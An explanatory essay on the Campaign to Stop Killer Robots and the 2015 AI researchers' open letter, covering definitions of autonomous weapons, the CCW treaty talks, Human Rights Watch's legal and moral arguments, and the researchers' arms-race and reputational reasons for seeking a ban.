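# The 2015 AI researchers' letter and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

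## Background: autonomous weapons, the treaty talks and the two groups

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Two groups have publicly called for an international ban on such weapons. The first, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of humanitarian and human rights organisations whose founders came largely from the movements against landmines and cluster bombs. It launched in April 2013, a few months after its first coordinator, Human Rights Watch (HRW), published the report "Losing Humanity". The second group is the more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then a new non-profit in Massachusetts, helped to organise the letter, which came out of computer science departments, technology companies and a few institutes concerned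 about the long-run dangers of AI.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also describes how such a weapon works. A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then register heat, shape, movement, speed or a radar echo. The weapon strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not choose the particular thing it hits, and probably does not know exactly when or where the strike will come.

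This definition doesn't require AI. An anti-personnel mine goes off when anyone steps on it, so the ICRC treats mines as simple autonomous weapons.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, although newspapers often confuse the two. It has no crew aboard, but a person at a control station picks the target and fires. The ICRC's definition also excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen. A drone counts as an autonomous weapon if it selects and engages targets itself once activated. Some loitering munitions, which hover over an area and then dive and destroy themselves on impact, do this. It is therefore hard to tell from a drone's appearance whether it is an autonomous weapon.

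Some missile defence systems do fit the definition, which makes them a harder case. Warships carry close-in weapon systems, rapid-firing guns that track and shoot down incoming missiles in the last seconds before impact, when a sailor would have little time to approve each shot. These guns differ from the weapons that most trouble campaigners in how armed forces use them. They fire at missiles and other projectiles, generally where there are no civilians, and a human operator watches and can call off the attack. Many autonomous weapons now in service are also fixed in place. The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening as armed forces broaden the range of targets and develop "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions. It has proved hard to word a ban that covers the weapons causing concern but exempts ships' defensive guns.

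In its early documents, the campaign used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons with no meaningful human role in choosing and attacking targets. The ICRC's definition is similar but focuses on what the weapon does after activation rather than on the quality of the human role.

### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds users of autonomous weapons as it does users of any other weapon. Two of its rules come up constantly in this debate. The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

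Both rules require judgement about a particular situation, and situations change. In one of the ICRC's examples, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look the same to a sensor as a soldier about to shoulder one, yet the law protects only the first. Someone using an ordinary weapon can make that judgement shortly before firing, but the ICRC argues that a commander using an autonomous weapon has to make it when activating the weapon, for every strike it might carry out while it is switched on. That is feasible for a gun that fires only at missiles over open sea, but much less so for a weapon that targets people in a town.

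States generally accept that the existing law applies, and the members of the main treaty forum reaffirmed this in 2019. They disagree about whether it is enough. Russia and the United States have opposed new binding rules, while the ICRC and many states want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates how armed forces use the rest.

### The treaty forum

That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. Its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or harm civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The convention itself contains mostly procedure. The prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers,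 and explosives left behind after a war. Any member state may propose a protocol on a kind of weapon not yet covered, so a ban on autonomous weapons could in principle become the sixth.

Campaigners who want to stop a weapon before it spreads can cite the convention's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. States adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon in war.

The CCW works by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if no member objects. One argument for this is that it keeps the big military powers in the talks, since they know that nobody can impose a rule on them there. But it also means that any of them can stop the talks from producing one.

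Halfway through the week of the November 2026 review conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the final night in Geneva. The majority offered one concession after another. At about two in the morning the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced it, the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, and the draft left open the legal status of whatever states were to elaborate.

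In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and at the end of 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. When the researchers published their letter in July 2015, governments had held two rounds of informal discussion and nobody had a mandate to negotiate.

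### Humanitarian disarmament

The campaign belongs to a tradition that its members call humanitarian disarmament, in which efforts to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people are led largely by non-governmental organisations. Cold War arms control, by contrast, was mostly about strategic balance, with rival powers bargaining over how many missiles each could keep. In 2025 Bonnie Docherty of HRW, speaking for nearly 100 campaigns, described the aim of humanitarian disarmament as to "prevent and remediate arms-inflicted human suffering and environmental harm" (Human Rights Now, *Humanitarian Disarmament Forum 2025*).

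The campaign's models are two treaties, one banning anti-personnel mines and the other banning cluster munitions. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines outright. A coalition of campaigners and sympathetic governments then negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW and had a treaty by the end of 1997. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area, some of which fail to go off and kill people years later. When the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a ban on them, another group of states adopted one outside the CCW in 2008.

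The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Critics take this as proof that such bans bind only the states that least need them. Supporters reply that the treaties made the weapons disreputable, which led even some states that had not joined to change their conduct. The same argument recurs over autonomous weapons, and I think the critics' case is stronger there if the leading military powers are also the leading developers of AI.

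The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions were also imperfect models because they could point to many people those weapons had already injured. In 2013 the campaign against killer robots was asking governments to ban weapons that mostly did not exist yet. The ban on blinding lasers is a closer parallel in timing, and the ICRC emphasizes it, arguing that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely developed and used the weapon. However, a mine is a crude autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, so the movement's best-known success, the mine ban, had already prohibited one type of autonomous weapon.

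Campaigners also drew a lesson from the two treaties about where to negotiate. Human Rights Now reports that participants in the 2025 forum wanted to keep pressing in the CCW where possible but give priority to the UN General Assembly, where states vote and one objecting state cannot hold up the rest.

### The AI safety community in early 2015

The AI safety community was small at the start of 2015. It consisted of researchers, institutes and donors concerned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and its main centres were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Its members worried mainly about a future system that surpassed people at most intellectual work and pursued goals that nobody had intended, rather than about weapons.

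FLI, the newer of the two groups, held its launch event at MIT in May 2014. Its five founders included the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who had also co-founded Skype and CSER. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) gives FLI's original mission as supporting "research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and developing optimistic visions of the future. This mission was broad enough to cover almost any technology, and the launch panel covered topics from personal genetics to AI.

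FLI's first large undertaking was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers excluded journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the founders of DeepMind, senior people from Google, academic computer scientists, economists, lawyers, and the writers most associated with the dangers of superhuman AI, among them Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. One session, with Elon Musk among the speakers, was about whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves, was science or fiction. The last morning's session on law and ethics was mostly about questions such as who pays when a self-driving car kills someone, but its topics also included military systems.

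One of the speakers in San Juan that morning was Heather Roff of the University of Denver. She belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a scholars' group founded in 2009 that had helped to found the campaign, so at least one person there had ties to both groups. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* mentions that she spoke about autonomous weapons.

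An open letter followed within days. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, had over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among its first signatories, and by 18 January more than 4,000 people had signed. The letter is short and mild, and does not mention weapons. It says that AI is progressing steadily, its potential benefits are huge, and researchers should work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable.

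In the attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) list autonomous weapons as one of five subjects for legal and ethical research. (Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, is co-author of the standard AI textbook.) They ask whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and whether they might make governments more willing to fight or set off "accidental" battles. They also ask how armies should fit the weapons into the chain of command, if they are lawful, so that somebody remains responsible, and how to define "meaningful human control", a phrase already in use in the campaign's circles.

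The document takes no position on a ban. It raises two questions that would follow if the organisations suggesting one are right: whether anybody can define autonomy precisely enough for the purpose, and whether states could enforce the ban. Autonomous weapons are among the short-term priorities, alongside self-driving cars and unemployment, while machines that surpass human performance have a separate long-term section. The document thus treats the weapons as a problem of the near future that does not depend on superhuman AI.

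On 28 July 2015 Russell and Toby Walsh announced a second open letter at a press conference during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires (Tegmark, *Open letter on AI weapons*, 2015). Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had also signed the January letter. In the second letter the signatories did take a position, requesting "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" (quoted in CSER, *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, 2015).

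## The humanitarian campaign's case for a ban

### How the coalition formed

Academics were the first to organise against autonomous weapons. In 2009 Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, founded ICRAC with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They wrote papers about the dangers of these weapons, and Sharkey also briefed journalists, but this had little effect. Sharkey told about 65 campaigners in London that it was like shouting down a wind tunnel (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*).

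Humanitarian groups took up the subject later. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, complained that they had hardly looked at it. Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, learned of the military research while writing an article about drones and called for a ban in April 2011. The British organisation Article 36 called for one in March 2012.

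On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and agreed to campaign together. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* lists the organisations as ICRAC, Article 36, HRW, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, Williams's Nobel Women's Initiative, and the Pugwash Conferences, which work against weapons of mass destruction.

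The coalition already existed when its best-known document, *Losing Humanity*, came out a month later, on 19 November 2012. Human Rights Watch (HRW) published it jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The coalition and the report drew on the same people. Bonnie Docherty of HRW and the Harvard clinic wrote the text with two students, Steve Goose of HRW edited it, Sharkey checked the technical parts, and Williams, who had encouraged HRW to take up the issue, commented on the report.

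Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy generally limited fully autonomous systems to nonlethal force for up to ten years, though senior officials could waive the rule. Human Rights Watch (2013) called it in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons.

The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. By then the Association for Aid and Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had joined, bringing the steering committee to nine members. In its launch statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) demanded that states ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any existed.

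Several of the campaign's leaders had worked on earlier weapons bans. Goose, who directed HRW's arms division, had helped bring about the bans on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Mary Wareham of HRW, the campaign's first coordinator, had worked on the mine and cluster munition treaties, and Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition from 2004 to 2011. Most of them were not engineers, and they relied heavily on ICRAC for technical arguments.

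### Telling civilians from fighters

HRW counted even a weapon with a human supervisor as "fully autonomous" if the supervisor could not really intervene, for instance because they were watching dozens of aircraft or had too little time to overrule the computer. HRW believed no fully autonomous weapon existed in 2012, but some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. HRW classed ships' close-in guns as "automatic" forerunners because they run through a preset sequence in a fairly predictable setting.

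Docherty's argument begins with the rule of distinction. In many recent wars fighters have worn no uniform, and soldiers have had to identify them by what they do. This requires judging intentions, which Docherty holds people do partly by recognising emotions they have felt themselves. In her example, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it, and open fire.

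Proportionality is even harder, because it requires weighing expected civilian deaths against a military gain, and the two have no common unit. Docherty imagines an autonomous aircraft that has correctly located an enemy leader in a city, on a street where cars come and go and a school bus may appear. The aircraft would have to keep revising its estimate of the harm and decide how much military value the leader's death would have at this point in the war. Courts judge such decisions by what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and Docherty doubts that anyone could program that standard into a robot. She has a similar worry about military necessity. A robot sentry that has knocked down an intruder may be unable to tell whether the person is badly wounded or faking, and may shoot again.

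Some roboticists thought that engineering could solve these problems. Ronald Arkin had designed an "ethical governor", software that estimates the military value of a strike and the likely damage to civilians. It permits fire only if the strike passes a set of legal and ethical tests. Arkin argued that a robot with this software might obey the law better than soldiers do, because it would take in more information and feel neither fear nor rage, but he accepted that it was too early to know. Others hoped for "strong AI", machines with the general thinking ability of a human. HRW replied that scientists disputed whether strong AI was possible, that armies would probably field the robots before it was ready, and that even a machine that reasoned as well as a person would lack compassion and an understanding of people.

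The last of these replies is the weakest. A machine without feelings cannot work out what a frightened mother intends by consulting its own fear, but it might learn to recognise fear from how frightened people move and sound. Human Rights Watch's wording became more cautious within a year. In 2012 it wrote that such robots "would be incapable" of meeting the legal standards. In *Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a set of questions and answers from October 2013, it wrote that there was "no certainty" that they could distinguish reliably. The later claim is easier to defend, but it makes this part of the case depend on how far the technology advances. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who announced the 2015 letter, later criticised the campaigners' focus on accidental targeting.

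HRW's argument about compassion is mainly about what soldiers refuse to do. The law may permit a soldier to shoot a child who is pointing a gun, but a soldier who thinks of his own children may hold fire and try to capture the child instead. HRW also pointed out that even hardened troops sometimes turn on a ruler who orders them to fire on their own people, whereas robots would not. HRW conceded that Arkin had a point about fear and rage, so its argument leaves open the empirical question of how the loss of emotion would affect civilians overall. The danger from dictators, however, does not depend on the machines making mistakes, because an autocrat would find them more useful the better they worked.

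Finally, HRW worried that leaders who risk no soldiers of their own may go to war more readily, and that civilians would then make up a larger share of the dead.

### The accountability gap

Docherty asked in 2012 who would be held responsible if an autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap*, published in April 2015, three months before the researchers' letter, considers each possible defendant in turn.

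The robot is the easiest to rule out as the party criminally responsible. War crimes require intent, which a robot does not have, and international criminal courts try only human beings. Punishment would not deter it or mean anything to it.

Prosecutors could convict a commander directly if they could show that the commander used the weapon to commit a crime. Otherwise they would have to rely on command responsibility, the doctrine that holds a superior responsible for a subordinate's crime if the superior knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. HRW argues that this doctrine would fail at almost every step. A robot has no intent, so it commits no crime for which the commander could answer. Even if a court overlooked that, the commander might have had no reason to expect the particular act, since the weapon chooses its own targets. A commander who did expect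 it might have been unable to stop it, because communications had failed or the robot moved too fast. Programmers and manufacturers are further from the event, and usually they would neither intend nor foresee it.

HRW finds civil suits no more effective. It uses the United States as its test case because American law generally favors people who sue. The US military is immune from claims over its combat activities and over acts in foreign countries. Its contractors are immune if they built the weapon to government specifications and did not mislead the government. Even without these immunities, a victim, probably poor and living in another country, would have to prove a defect in very complex software. A no-fault scheme could pay compensation, but HRW objects that it would not establish anyone's guilt.

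HRW allows one exception, for a commander who recklessly deploys a weapon knowing that it may attack civilians. Critics of the argument can build on that exception, since states could require commanders to know how a weapon behaves before they use it and punish those who do not. The civil half of the argument also has less to do with autonomy than it seems. One of the precedents HRW cites is *Koohi v. United States*, in which an American court rejected a claim by victims' families against the makers of the Aegis naval combat system after a US warship shot down a civilian aircraft. The ship's crew had made the decision to fire. Autonomy would mainly widen the gap in criminal law, where liability depends largely on what a person intended or foresaw.

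### Human dignity and the Martens clause

The argument from dignity would apply even to a weapon that only ever hit lawful targets. HRW bases it on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which recognizes everyone's inherent dignity, and on Kant's idea that every person has a worth that others must respect. HRW argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means, so letting a machine decide to kill someone disrespects that person.

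Campaigners also had tactical reasons to favor this argument. At the London meeting in April 2013, one workshop discussed what to say if the weapons proved more precise than soldiers. Asaro reported that campaigners could argue from consequences, since dangerous versions would probably spread, but that arguing from rights was stronger. Goose told the same meeting that the moral argument would "carry the day" and spoke of an "ugh" factor, the disbelief people feel on hearing that nobody would be making the decision.

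An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that a shell does not respect its victims either. The campaign has to answer that a person chose to fire the shell, so the dispute becomes about what counts as a human choice. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon has also decided that people may die, although not which people. Goose (2014), in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, states the campaign's requirement that a human have meaningful control over the decisions to target and kill in each individual attack. A reader who thinks the decision to activate the weapon is enough human control will not find the dignity argument persuasive.

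HRW linked this moral objection to the law through the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause still protects civilians and combatants under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". So a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it. HRW reads humanity as compassion and the ability to protect, and argues that machines would lack both. As evidence of public conscience, it cited a June 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 68 percent of those with a view opposed the weapons, as did 73 percent of active-duty military personnel.

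Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force. Some treat its two principles as independent standards that a weapon can violate, and others as a guide to interpreting the rest of the law. *Precedent for Preemption*, a Human Rights Watch memorandum for diplomats from November 2015, acknowledges both readings and says that states should consider the principles either way. By 2018 Human Rights Watch was arguing more firmly that the weapons would violate both principles. One online poll in one country is weak evidence of what the public conscience dictates, and Human Rights Watch had written in 2012 that there was no consensus. The clause is probably a better reason for governments to make new law than for a court to find the weapons already illegal.

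### Why ban the weapons before they existed

The campaign wanted to prohibit development and production as well as use, because humanitarian law mostly governs how armed forces use weapons and does little to stop anyone building them. Human Rights Watch's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) argues that a ban could not wait. Once governments have spent heavily on a weapon and written it into their war plans, they are reluctant to give it up, especially if their rivals have it. If one state acquires it, others may feel they have to follow. Engineers would also improve such weapons by trial and error, and some of the errors would happen in war.

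The prohibition on development would cover research only on technology that had no use other than in fully autonomous weapons, or that somebody explicitly intended for them. It would not affect self-driving cars or remotely piloted drones.

In 2013 nobody could prove whether engineers would manage to make the weapons safe for civilians, so HRW appealed to the precautionary principle, which it took from environmental law. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But precaution can also support the case against a ban. If Arkin is right that robots could spare civilians whom soldiers would have killed, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Participants in the London workshop on opposing arguments discussed this possibility, and Nash admitted that they did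 not have a "slam-dunk" answer to everything they had heard.

### Blinding lasers as the precedent

The best evidence that states would ban a weapon in advance was their 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The United States and China both had prototypes at the time. The Red Cross had convened four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and it warned governments that the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to export them on a large scale. Its publicity used photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. The United States at first opposed a ban, but governments came to believe that their armies would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

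HRW's *Precedent for Preemption* drew parallels between killer robots and blinding lasers. People felt revulsion at both weapons, feared that they would spread to repressive governments and armed groups, and disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited them. The legal disagreement did not prevent a treaty on blinding lasers. India thought the lasers were already unlawful and took this as a reason to add a protocol. Sweden agreed that they were unlawful but wanted an explicit rule, because general principles left other states room for doubt.

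The comparison with the laser protocol is imperfect because the protocol bans only use and transfer, whereas the campaign also wanted to ban development and production. Human Rights Watch had to turn to other treaties, such as those on chemical weapons and landmines, for precedents for the broader ban.

The larger problem is that states would have to give up a lot. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combined two historical studies, her own and one by Sean Watts, into a list of twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Blinding lasers had many of these features. The ban was narrow, armies knew exactly what they were giving up, and they could still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Crootof judges that only one of the twelve, an active civil society, is present for autonomous weapons. These weapons can do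 things that no other weapon can, some are already in service, and inspectors would struggle to detect a violation because the autonomy is hidden in the weapon.

HRW had acknowledged that autonomous weapons were a much broader and more revolutionary class, and had concluded that this made a ban more urgent. That may be true, but Crootof was asking whether states would agree to one, and powerful states will be slow to renounce a weapon that could transform war. Their conduct at the November 2026 conference is what one would expect from her analysis. Crootof still favoured a new framework treaty to regulate the weapons.

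### Whether existing law is enough

Most of the governments that spoke in 2013 expressed concern about the weapons. Only the United Kingdom publicly opposed a ban, arguing that existing humanitarian law would suffice. Before the treaty talks of April 2015, the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* also opposed a ban, arguing that the weapons comply with the law of armed conflict and that the United States should make clear it does not intend to ban them.

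This reply is awkward for the campaign, because HRW's own argument implies that the weapons would break existing law, which raises the question of why a new treaty is needed. Campaigners raised this question themselves in London. Docherty, reporting on the legal workshop, said that a specific treaty would be easier to enforce, would stigmatize the weapon more, and could cover production as well as use. HRW added in its November 2013 memorandum that states had made separate treaties on biological and chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions, even though general rules already limited their use. A ban would also spare governments from judging the weapons case by case. Many review the legality of each new weapon on their own and could easily reach different conclusions.

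The defenders of existing law have a better argument when an autonomous weapon would be lawful, such as in an attack in a desert with no civilians nearby. General law would permit that attack and forbid the same weapon in a town, which looks like the right result, while a ban would forbid both. In *Mind the Gap*, HRW responds with the example of cluster munitions. Defenders of those weapons had often described a lawful strike on a military target in an empty desert, yet even generally responsible armies went on to use them widely in populated areas. HRW expects that autonomous weapons would spread from permitted uses to others in the same way.

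The Phalanx, a close-in gun for ships, is a test of this prediction. The US Navy first installed it on a ship in 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft. Later models could also fire at small gunboats and helicopters, and in 2005 the US Army placed a land version at its bases in Iraq to intercept rockets and mortar rounds. Its uses did widen over 25 years, as HRW would predict, but it did not become a weapon for hunting people. This history supports strict limits on targets and locations at least as well as it supports a complete ban.

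Human Rights Watch rejected that compromise. As late as December 2016, it maintained that only an absolute ban could deal with all the concerns (Human Rights Watch, 2016). By 2020 it was asking for a broader treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and ban weapons that operate without it (Human Rights Watch, *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, 2020).

### A method from the landmine campaign

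Williams reminded the London meeting that the landmine campaigners had held their first conference in the same city twenty years earlier, and that people had called their goal utopian. Goose said the new campaign would copy the old one. A wide coalition of organisations would lead, a core group of sympathetic governments would take up the cause, and both would work with the Red Cross and UN agencies. The steering committee made the main decisions, and national groups could campaign in their own way.

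The campaign required everyone who joined to support its call for a ban, and it kept to that one demand. Many activists also objected to armed drones, but the campaign did not seek to ban them. Nor did it try to define a fully autonomous weapon exactly, since governments usually agree on definitions at the end of treaty negotiations, as they had with cluster munitions. This narrow focus made it easier to build a coalition in 2013. But leaving the definition open postponed the hardest question, and opponents were already asking how a ban would affect defensive systems.

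Legal research took up much of the effort. Richard Moyes of Article 36 reported from another workshop that quantity mattered as well as quality, because it helped to be able to point to more documents than the opponents had. Human Rights Watch (HRW) and the Harvard clinic produced many of these documents. HRW's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists four publications between November 2012 and May 2014 alone. HRW addressed the memorandum of November 2013 to the diplomats about to decide whether the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) should discuss the subject, and it published *Mind the Gap* in the month of the second round of talks. Meanwhile, ICRAC was collecting scientists' signatures for its own statement.

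Diplomats took up the issue quickly in 2013. In May Christof Heyns, Alston's successor as special rapporteur, presented a report to the UN Human Rights Council that called for national moratoria on the weapons, and 20 states responded. Another 15 spoke on the issue for the first time at the General Assembly that autumn. On 15 November the CCW's members agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts the following year, though any one of them could have blocked the decision. By then the campaign had grown to 48 organisations in 23 countries.

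The campaign claimed much of the credit. That claim is plausible, because before October 2012 almost no government had said anything in public about the subject outside its military planning papers, though Heyns and the Pentagon's directive surely helped too. Governments had agreed only to discuss the issue. Goose counted some four dozen that had made statements by mid-2014. All of them agreed that the issue needed attention, but he described most of the statements as vague expressions of concern or interest. Pakistan was the only state he named as having spoken of a prohibition.

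## The AI researchers' case for a ban

In the four-paragraph letter that Russell and Walsh announced in Buenos Aires, the signatories predicted what would happen if governments built autonomous weapons that worked. They left out most of the humanitarian case, including whether a robot could tell a civilian from a soldier, who would answer for its crimes, and whether letting a machine choose whom to kill offends human dignity.

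### From an arms race to the black market

Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) bases its forecast on the judgement that armed forces could deploy such weapons within years rather than decades, "practically if not legally". The signatories could speak as experts on this question, though not on the legal and moral ones. The judgement also explains their urgency, since governments could safely put off a ban on weapons that were half a century away.

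The signatories thought a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2013 Human Rights Watch had given this as one of several reasons for acting early, but for the researchers it was the main issue. They acknowledged that using machines could spare the owner's soldiers and that leaders might then go to war more readily, but they thought it mattered more whether the race began at all.

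The signatories expected an arms race in autonomous weapons to spread further than the nuclear one because these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly or hard-to-obtain materials. Every significant military power could therefore mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Some would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators who want to control their people, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The signatories considered the weapons ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing the members of one ethnic group. They concluded that a military AI arms race would not benefit humanity and that a ban should prevent it.

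The case for a ban depends heavily on terrorists getting the weapons from armies, because a treaty between states would do little to stop terrorists who could make their own. Walsh addressed this in an article for The Conversation on the day the letter was released. He accepted that a ban would not stop the technology, because self-driving cars and autonomous weapons have so much in common. But he argued that terrorists would have to develop the weapons instead of buying them, and that armies could still use defensive technology against them. His model was the ban on blinding lasers, which no arms manufacturer sells even though doctors use lasers to correct eyesight.

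Russell gave a fuller answer to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. In its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he conceded that nobody could contain the software and said that a treaty should control the physical weapons. He said a group such as Islamic State could convert civilian drones in small numbers but could not run a factory producing millions unnoticed. He added that autonomy offers little advantage in small numbers, since people can fly the drones themselves. The purpose of a ban would therefore be to prevent mass production.

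Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and terrorism, was less certain that the more advanced systems would spread. In the 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*, he pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had perhaps a billion dollars in resources and still failed to produce a working biological weapon. Russell replied that companies were already selling autonomous weapons, but none were selling biological ones. If he is right, autonomous weapons would reach terrorists mainly through the arms trade, which governments can regulate.

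Because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, a ban on them is also harder to enforce, and the signatories did not discuss enforcement. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but a factory making autonomous weapons may look much like one making drones for human pilots. Russell proposed to the Lords that a treaty should also set design rules for remotely piloted weapons, so that nobody could make them autonomous just by changing the software. He took the Chemical Weapons Convention as his model because it involves industry in tracking chemicals that have civilian uses.

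### The fear of a backlash

The signatories' other argument was that AI weapons could damage the field's reputation. They wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and do not want others to tarnish the field by doing so. This could cause a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. They compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and with the physicists who supported bans on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers.

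Russell made the same point on American public radio that day. He called the idea of robots tracking and killing people "repulsive" and said it could turn the public against AI research and robots in general (GBH, 2015). In her introduction to the 2021 podcast, Emilia Javorsky, who led the Future of Life Institute's work on the weapons, credited much of the public's goodwill towards biotechnology to the early ban on biological weapons. She contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which she said had held back the peaceful use of nuclear power for decades.

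The comparison is suggestive but too simple. Reactor accidents and high costs did a lot to turn people against nuclear power, and the ban on biological weapons did not prevent fierce opposition to genetically modified crops. The backlash argument is also the part of the letter furthest from the humanitarian campaign, because it concerns harm to a scientific field and its future users rather than to the people the weapons attack. But it gave computer scientists a professional reason to sign, in addition to the reasons any citizen might have.

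The signatories opposed these weapons but not all military work. They wrote that AI could make battlefields safer in many ways, especially for civilians, without creating new tools for killing. Some governments worried that a treaty would restrict civilian research. Russell (2019), in *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer*, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, said that as far as he knew AI researchers did not share this worry, because biology and chemistry had flourished under the bans on biological and chemical weapons. He expected a treaty to make researchers more willing to work on defence, since they would no longer fear their results being used in autonomous weapons.

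### Why people worried about advanced AI took up the cause

The letter does not mention machines that surpass human intelligence, although several of its best-known signatories had been warning about them. Walsh, Russell and Tegmark gave only partly overlapping reasons for supporting the letter.

Walsh's arguments were the least tied to the long-run dangers of AI. In his article, he wrote that almost every technology can do good or harm, so society has to choose which. AI could help with poverty, the cost of health care and climate change, or it could start a new arms race. A reader who thought superhuman AI was impossible could accept all of this.

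Russell objected on moral grounds before strategic ones. When Human Rights Watch asked for his support in 2013, he suggested a professional rule that computer scientists should not design algorithms that can decide to kill people. By the time of the 2021 podcast, he also saw an agreement not to race on weapons as a way to begin cooperation on AI more generally. He said governments tend to treat AI as a race in which the winner dominates everyone else. He considered this a mistake because AI with human-level abilities could create almost unlimited wealth, and one country having it would not deprive another. He thought even a modest agreement on preventing accidental escalation would help by building trust between the technologists of rival armed forces.

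Javorsky went further, arguing that if governments could not agree that AI should not kill people based on sensor data, they would probably fail at the harder decisions to come. This makes the weapons a test case for controlling AI, though it may be an unfair one. Governments guard their freedom of action over weapons more closely than over almost anything else, so they could fail to agree on weapons and still agree on other matters, such as safety standards for commercial systems.

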